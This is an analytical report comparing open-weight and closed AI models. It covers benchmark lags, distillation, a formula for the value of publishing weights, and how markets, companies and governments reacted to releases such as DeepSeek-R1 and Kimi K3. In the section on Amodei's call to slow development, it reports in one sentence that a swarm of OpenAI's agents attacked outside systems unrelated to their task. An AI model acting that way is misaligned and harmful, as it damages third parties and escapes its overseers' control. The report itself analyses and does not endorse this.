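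Epoch AI uses an average of this kind, which combines many tests into one score, and found that open models lagged closed ones by four months between January and May 2026. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher.

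The lag also depends on the kind of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

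CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, four months older, so the length of its lag depended on the skill tested. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla reports an especially wide gap in finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent.

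Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train specifically for tests they can see, and Epoch AI suspects open developers do this more aggressively. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

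The lag also depends on whether it is measured to a model's launch or to the publication of its weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), and published the weights twelve days later. At launch, Moonshot was 52 days behind Fable 5.1. The 64-day figure applies to someone waiting to download the weights, but 52 days is a better guide to Moonshot's position in the race.

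Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, Alibaba has moved closer to the frontier without reducing the lag of open-weight models.

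### Whether the lag is shrinking

On some measures, open models' lag has shrunk since 2024 or 2025. On cyber tasks, AISI estimated a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a larger drop on a general index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

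Other measures show no such trend. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for early 2026 is slightly longer than its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The LessWrong post found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Raschka's figures go up and down. The gap on cyber tasks may also have stopped narrowing. Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open model from the autumn with a closed one from June, and concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

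Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are taking steadily less time to catch up with closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a closed model that could do something new, and ask how long open models took to match it. In the first era, Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after nearly a year and a half. Open models then took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of agents. On this evidence, the catch-up time roughly halved from each era to the next.

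The halving depends partly on the choice of starting model, since open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5. Closed developers have also been releasing models more often, with the average time between frontier releases falling from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Open developers were catching up in fewer months, but they were still two or three releases behind. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its average time between releases gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases.

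The evidence best fits a lag of a few months since 2024, with no clear trend. The same lag means a larger gap in ability if the frontier moves faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, a four-month lag now covers as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

### How followers caught up

Published weights can't explain most of this catching up, because the leading models were closed. DeepSeek couldn't download OpenAI's o1 before it built R1, and Moonshot couldn't download Claude. Followers do learn from each other's releases, as Moonshot did when it adopted DeepSeek-V3's design. These releases help a company match the best open-weight model, but the company needs something else to reach the frontier.

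Companies with less computing power might catch up through better research. DeepSeek's shortage of chips gave it a strong reason to find methods that save computing power, and several of its inventions spread to other companies. But the leaders can afford more experiments and better pay. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most computing power to find new methods faster, as OpenAI and Google did with reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model.

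Followers can also copy the leaders' methods by reading papers, hiring the leaders' former staff, or working out a method after seeing that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a new training run. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many others have taken their knowledge from universities to the largest companies.

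Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model. Withholding weights doesn't stop a follower that pays for access. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. It guesses that distillation can make a follower's computing power several times as effective, but probably not the roughly ten times needed to match the leaders' computing power.

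Suppose a follower's lag depends only on effective computing power (the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently a company uses it), and the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold each year. A follower with a tenth as much is then 12 months behind. If distillation quadruples the follower's effective computing power, the leader has only 2.5 times as much, and the lag falls to just under five months. This is close to the measured lag, but many other combinations of assumptions would give a similar result.

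Distillation has limits. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9 per cent of the AIME competition problems, about two fifths of the 32-billion-parameter version's score. Distilled models also tend to be weaker on subjects that their training examples don't cover. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself. The leader can also limit distillation by reserving its best models for chosen customers, although it then gives up revenue.

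Published weights are therefore probably a minor reason the best followers are so close to the leader. They may be a larger reason so many companies are close to the best followers, although the designs and training methods these companies are known to have copied were also described in published papers.

### How much a release adds when there are other routes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple way to think about these alternatives. It examines misuse, specifically whether withholding a dangerous model delays attackers more than defenders. Applying this comparison to new competitors goes beyond the paper's focus, although Commey mentions well-funded competitors among those who might steal or distil a model.

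Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights private, and someone who wants them finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year. After *t* years, the probability that this person has found one is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If the developer had published the weights, the probability would have been 1 from the start. The difference between the two is e^(−λ*t*), so if the model is worth *q* to this person, the release has added, on average,

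*q* · e^(−λ*t*).

Commey's main example assumes a λ of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who would wait just over a year on average for a substitute, and 0.70 for defenders, who would wait about 17 months. After one year, a release has added 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders, who gain more because they would have waited longer. Both rates are illustrative, and Commey says that nobody has measured the real ones.

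The same formula implies that a release most helps the competitors with the fewest alternatives. A large company that would match the model in four months on average has a λ of 3, so after a year the release has added only 0.05*q*. A start-up that would take five years has a λ of 0.2, so the release has added 0.82*q*. The large company could still benefit more if it had enough chips to get much more out of the model, but its *q* would have to be over 16 times the start-up's.

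Gains that last less than a year can still matter in a race, however. After three months the release is still worth 0.47*q* to the large company. If the leader published its best model, its closest rivals would gain a lot at first, even though they would soon have caught up anyway. When a follower publishes a model, the leader's closest rivals usually have better ones already, so their *q* is close to zero, apart from whatever they learn from the design.

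The rates for different routes add together. Suppose a follower would find a substitute at a rate of 0.4 through distillation, 0.3 through its own research and 0.25 through copied methods and hired staff. Its λ is then 0.95, and a release adds 0.39*q* after a year. If the leaders stopped all distillation, λ would fall to 0.55 and the release would add 0.58*q*, because the follower would have fewer other ways to catch up.

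In the model, a person either has a substitute or lacks one, and the different routes are independent. But in a race, a half-finished substitute is useful too, and a single breakthrough can speed up several routes at once. The model also keeps *q* fixed, although an AI model's value to a competitor falls as newer ones appear. In the basic version, people can use an AI model as soon as its weights are public, which is wrong for a start-up that would need 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Commey also considers a version with a delay between publication and use.

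### What sets the leader's margin

How long the leading developer could stop for safety work without losing its lead depends on how soon a rival would overtake it, and the nearest rival is usually another closed developer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. With the two companies tied, neither could have stopped for long without falling behind, regardless of what Moonshot or DeepSeek published.

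A hypothetical example shows when open-weight developers matter. Developer A leads. Two closed developers, B and C, need one and two months to reach A's present level, and D, which publishes its weights, needs four. E has plenty of chips but a poor model, and needs ten months on its own or five if it builds on D's weights.

| Who stops | Nearest developer still working | A's margin |
|---|---|---|
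| A | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D | 4 months |
| A, B, C and D, if D has published its weights | E | 5 months |
| A, B, C and D, if D has kept its weights private | E | 10 months |

If A stops alone, D does not affect the margin. If all three closed developers stop, D sets the margin, but it would be four months behind whether or not it had published anything. D's decision to publish changes the margin only when D stops too, because E can continue from D's last release. Persuading D to stop then gains A one extra month, instead of the six it would gain if D's weights were closed.

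A company like E could also matter sooner. If its chips let it improve on D's model faster than D could, it might reach A's level in three months. A's margin would then depend on E as soon as A, B and C had stopped, and D's release would have shortened that margin by a month.

If American companies paused, their nearest rivals would be Chinese companies. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The nearest Chinese company might be an open-weight developer such as Moonshot, or a closed one if Alibaba's claims for Qwen4-Max are accurate. A ban on publishing weights would not stop either company from training models.

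The lag is only a rough guide to the leader's margin, even when the nearest rival is an open-weight developer. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, while the margin depends on how soon the follower will reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* makes this distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps.

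By Mozilla's figures, open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, but at their current pace they would catch up in 3.1 months if the closed developers stopped. Mozilla measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open models. Catching up could just as easily take longer than 4.4 months if the open developers had been relying on distillation.

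The leader's margin can be larger than public scores indicate, because developers often keep a model secret for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a wait of 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Suppose a follower releases a model 90 days after the leader released an equally good one. If the leader had already held its model for 114 days and the follower had held its own for 30, the follower was actually 174 days behind. Closed rivals also keep unreleased models secret from each other, so a leader deciding whether to stop may not know which rival is closest or how close it is.

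## How labs, investors and governments have reacted to open releases

An open release may lead rival companies to hurry, investors to move their money and governments to step in, even if they never download the weights. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 probably caused more alarm than any other open-weight models, so these reactions should be easiest to find after their releases. But companies and governments had already planned much of what they did after each release. They were also reacting to the fact that a Chinese company had built such a good model, which would have been news even if the company had kept the weights private.

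### DeepSeek-R1

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent, wiping a record $589 billion off its market value. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, uses the episode to illustrate how long a market may need to understand a release. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips. That fear was more about DeepSeek's costs than its decision to publish the weights. DeepSeek had said in December 2024 that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million.

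The companies that buy the chips did not cut their plans:

| Company | Before January 27, 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and partners | $500 billion over four years (announced January 21) | Kept the plan |
| Microsoft | About $80 billion in the year to June 2025 (announced January 3) | Kept the plan |
| Meta | $60–65 billion for 2025 (announced January 24) | $64–72 billion (April) |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $53 billion spent in 2024 | $75 billion for 2025 (February), then $85 billion (July) |

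Some of the economic models predict that free AI models reduce investment. R1 produced no visible reduction, though nobody can tell whether spending would have risen faster without it. R1 probably didn't cause much of the increase either, because companies plan data centres many months ahead. Meta attributed its own increase to extra data centres and more expensive hardware. American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

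OpenAI's response is the best evidence that an open release made a leading company hurry. On January 27 Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but he didn't say which ones. OpenAI released its o3-mini reasoning model four days later, though Altman had already said on January 17 that it would come out in a couple of weeks.

R1 more plausibly caused some other changes at OpenAI. On January 23 Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, and in February the company began to show users more of the model's reasoning. He also told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and two months later he announced plans for the open-weight model that became gpt-oss. These were decisions about what to release and to whom. Launching a finished model a few weeks early puts pressure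 on competitors, but it doesn't advance the state of the art.

American policy is harder to connect to R1. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A week before R1 came out, the Biden administration issued much broader export rules, which covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. R1 may have contributed to the restriction, but officials under Biden had already considered one, and Trump reversed the decision in July.

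The most likely effect of R1, a Chinese model, on policy was to make American officials want to compete in open models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish them, partly because such models could become global standards.

R1 seems to have strengthened Amodei's existing support for stronger chip controls. He had called for them in a newspaper article two weeks before its release, and ChinaTalk quotes him as writing afterwards that DeepSeek's releases made them "even more existentially important". He said Anthropic had known for over a year that DeepSeek was probably the most capable Chinese developer. In his view, the change was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier.

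### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27, so most of the public argument began before anyone outside the company could download the model. Within three days, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

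Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that the launch of K3 fed a sharp sell-off in American and South Korean chip shares. According to InternetUA, an index of chip companies fell about 10 per cent over the week that ended on July 17. K3 can't account for the whole fall, because most of that week's trading took place before the launch.

Investors also had some reason to worry about closed developers' revenue. InternetUA reports that the delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones. Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 per cent of the money. Closed developers could be losing much more than that 4 per cent, because some customers who now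 pay very little would otherwise have paid the closed developers' prices.

American officials reacted more harshly to Moonshot's K3 than to R1. On July 21 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports both statements. Kratsios's accusation concerned distillation, so Moonshot could have faced it even if it had kept K3 closed.

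Similar demands had begun before K3. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), dated July 16, Hong Kong time, reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. The American government had also restricted closed models the previous month. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reported that it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's. K3 probably made existing worries more urgent and gave officials a particular company to punish.

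Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Krikorian counts 35 companies among the first signatories. The list later grew to more than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

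The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think letting more people examine a model makes it safer. They ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

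The letter's signatories say that competition "spurs innovation". They therefore make much the same prediction about the speed of progress as people who worry about open weights, but present it as a benefit. The letter does not mention China or discuss whether more competition might lead companies to neglect safety.

On July 28, the day after Moonshot published the weights, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The timing is at most weak evidence that the release prompted their statement, since organising so many people takes longer than a day.

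### Whether anyone calmed down

Other leading developers publicly supported Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026, less than two months after Moonshot published K3's weights, so a strong free rival evidently didn't stop them. This is the most plausible example of an open release having a calming effect on the race.

But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two main reasons, and neither had anything to do with open weights. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that had no connection to their task. He also thinks that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*

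That condition makes the size of the lead very important. Suppose the Americans are seven months ahead, the average that Epoch AI found for the period since 2023. If they halve their speed while Chinese companies advance at the Americans' old speed, the Chinese draw level after 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, which leaves seven extra months for safety work. If K3 persuaded them that the lead was four months, they would expect only four extra months. For anyone who reasons this way, a strong release from a rival is a reason to hurry, while a disappointing release could calm a leader that had feared something better.

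Anthropic says in its account of AI competition in 2028 that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would leave much more time for safety, if the Americans chose to use it that way. Bauschard replies that an overwhelming lead could also frighten China into acting before the lead became permanent, for example by attacking Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects.

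Others think the United States is already secure enough to slow down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more than a few months of research. The article *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that only it can produce a frontier model. Both are calm reactions to K3, but they come from commentators rather than labs, investors or governments, and Parrack's confidence rests on how many chips each country has, which no release of weights can reveal.

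Governments could also test K3. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the British and American testing centres judged recent Chinese models to be significantly behind in hacking ability. American officials don't seem to have cited this finding as a reason to slow down, though it ought to reassure them. On September 13 Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins".

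One company, the Chinese start-up 01.AI, stopped trying to train the largest models and began building business products on DeepSeek's models. Economic models predict that newcomers will do this when good free models exist. However, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, announced the retreat from very large models in early January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's earlier V3 could have influenced him, but so could the cost of training. Other Chinese companies responded to DeepSeek's success by starting to train large models of their own.

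A few reactions looked calm, but no leading developer or government has said that seeing an open model persuaded it to slow down. This is only moderate evidence that none did, because a company might keep such a decision to itself, particularly if it was trying to raise money. Altman, by contrast, publicly promised to bring releases forward.

### Bond yields around 47 releases

Björkegren looked for a broader reaction in the bond market. A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying it at its current price. When yields rise, governments and companies pay more to borrow. He measured yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of 10 basis points adds $1 million a year to the interest on $1 billion of new borrowing.

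The study covers 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. Its simplest method compares long-term American government bond yields 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after each release. Yields rose by a median of about 10 basis points around open releases and fell by a median of about 10 around closed ones.

The windows around different releases overlap, so Björkegren also used a regression that tries to separate their effects. It treats each day's change in yield as

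effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + average daily trend + noise.

A release counts as nearby if it falls within 15 trading days. The regression estimates a separate effect for each day of the window, such as three days before a release or five days after, and the total change is the sum of these effects. The table shows the results in basis points.

| Bonds and method | Around open releases | Around closed releases | Difference |
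|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term government bonds, simple median | About +10 | About −10 | About 20 |
| 30-year government bonds, regression | +11 to +15 | −13 to −18 | 27 to 30 |
| 30-year inflation-protected bonds, regression | +7 to +9 | −7 to −10 | 15 to 18 |

For ordinary 30-year bonds, chance alone would produce a difference this large between open and closed releases less than 1 per cent of the time, if the method's assumptions hold. The evidence for the rise around open releases is weaker, as chance would produce a rise that large 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Björkegren also compared the results with 5,000 random sets of dates, and the difference between open and closed releases was still unusually large. It was not due to the models' test scores, their distance from the frontier or, among the open ones, whether a Chinese company had made them.

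He offers several explanations. In theory, yields rise when people expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. Investors might think that open models make such an extreme outcome more likely. They might also expect many more companies to borrow money to adapt open models and build their own computing clusters, or expect open models to spread the gains from AI differently. The dates could also coincide with unrelated economic news.

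The explanation about borrowing is the most relevant to investment. If it is right, open models increase total spending on AI, but a hospital that buys servers to run Qwen does not help a closed developer pay for its next training run. Shares in American AI companies may have done worse around open releases than around closed ones, which would be consistent with lost revenue, but the data are too noisy to tell.

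Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved similarly around open and closed releases, so they don't support the idea that open releases bring expected dates forward more. But the comparison is between different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights. That would require knowing how forecasts would have moved if DeepSeek had launched R1 as a closed model.

The sample is also smaller than 47 windows suggests, because the windows overlap. Each covers 31 trading days, for a total of 1,457, but the whole period has only about 700, so the average day falls inside about two windows. The regression therefore has to assume that the effects of different releases simply add up. Thirty-year yields also often move by 20 basis points in a month for reasons unrelated to AI. When Björkegren left out two or four releases at a time, the difference was sometimes no longer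 statistically significant. He warns that the data are limited, and a few dozen more releases could easily change the result.

### What companies say and what they gain

Companies give several reasons for publishing or withholding weights, and most of these reasons serve the company's own interests. The reasons could still be right, but a company's argument is better evidence of what it believes when acting on it would cost the company money.

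In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg explained that publishing models doesn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta depends on Apple's phones. And he thought closing the models wouldn't keep them from the Chinese government, because it has good spies. Meta had been less open in 2023, when, according to Björkegren, it tried to get the leaked LLaMA weights taken down a few months before it published Llama 2. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the risks of superintelligence. By then Meta was spending far more on AI, so it also had a commercial reason for caution.

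Nvidia gains from open models because anyone who runs one needs chips. Its head, Jensen Huang, said in July 2026 that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, and he opposed the slowdown that other executives supported in September. Both positions should help Nvidia sell chips. They also suggest that he doesn't share the fear investors had after R1 and K3 that free models would reduce demand for computing power.

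OpenAI has given different reasons at different times for holding back its work. It cited misuse when it held back GPT-2, and both competition and safety when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023. Björkegren quotes Sutskever as expecting it to become "completely obvious" within a few years that open-sourcing AI is unwise. Björkegren also reports some critics' observation that the industry became secretive at about the time its models became worth money.

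OpenAI's current position is unclear. It signed the July letter, and Altman called open source an important part of the ecosystem, according to a reporter's summary in *AI #179 Part 2*. But a few days before the letter, Dean Ball, who runs strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants open models to exist but not to dominate. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

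In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and that it held back for six months some generative AI papers that it considered strategically important. Researchers told the newspaper that the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. The policy lost Google some goodwill among scientists, so the company presumably thought rivals would learn something useful from the papers. Google kept publishing the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which suggests that it was more worried about giving away its methods than the weights of models that trail its best.

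Anthropic has the most complicated position. In 2023 its CEO, Dario Amodei, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he said the company had never advocated banning open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main concern was that an authoritarian government might build better AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He considered it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights were public, since the worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

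Open weights mattered more to his second concern, which was misuse and models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He doubted the signatories' view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation.

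Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. This counts against the accusation that he only wants to protect his business. Mandatory tests would burden Anthropic too, but chip controls and limits on distillation would hurt those same Chinese competitors. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The state newspaper China Daily put it more bluntly in the headline *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). China's government also has an interest in promoting that explanation.

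Critics made a similar objection to *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. Rules that slow everyone equally could benefit the leader by preserving its lead. But Anthropic committed itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did the same. Amodei also disclosed a training delay in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These actions are more convincing than a signature on a letter, though outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back.

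Amodei's argument also applies to his own company, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that leading the industry makes it easier to improve other companies' safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A closed developer can therefore speed up a race by being ahead, even if it publishes no weights. If so, people who object to open models for intensifying competition should also worry about Anthropic's releases.

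In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Gold (2026) asked Amodei to show his sincerity by supporting a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thought this would slow AI down. Companies would have much more trouble recovering the cost of a training run if anyone could host the resulting model. But the law would exempt models used only internally, so a leading company could keep its best model private and use it for research. If it did release the model, its closest rivals would get it the same day. The proposal might therefore slow progress at the frontier while making the race closer.

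### What governments want

China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considers the risks of the releases so far acceptable. Webster lists several benefits to China: foreigners build products on Chinese technology and may think better of China or buy its cloud services; start-ups attract staff and investors; and cheap models put pressure on expensive American ones. In Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, instead offered AI as an "international public good" and warned of "new historical injustices" from unequal access. The desire to gain influence abroad and weaken American chip controls explains the policy at least as well as generosity does.

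The policy could change. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance this against openness. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict releases, because the government already watches domestic internet use closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a more likely reason would be that open models had made cyberattacks on Chinese interests too dangerous.

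Fedasiuk describes two camps in the United States. One wants to restrict or ban Chinese models for reasons of security and intellectual property, and the other relies on them and fears the cost of a ban. By early August the administration had supported open-source software and threatened to punish covert copying. American and Chinese officials often describe each other's actions as a bid for dominance. When Amodei wrote an essay in September asking Washington to keep powerful chips from China, China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Later that month, the two governments nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

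Chip controls could also encourage more open releases. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve all their potential users, which makes publishing weights more attractive because other companies can then run the models on their own hardware. Moonshot's shortage after the K3 launch is an example. If the United States tightens chip controls after each strong Chinese release, it will slow the training of later models but also give Chinese companies another reason to publish the ones they do build.
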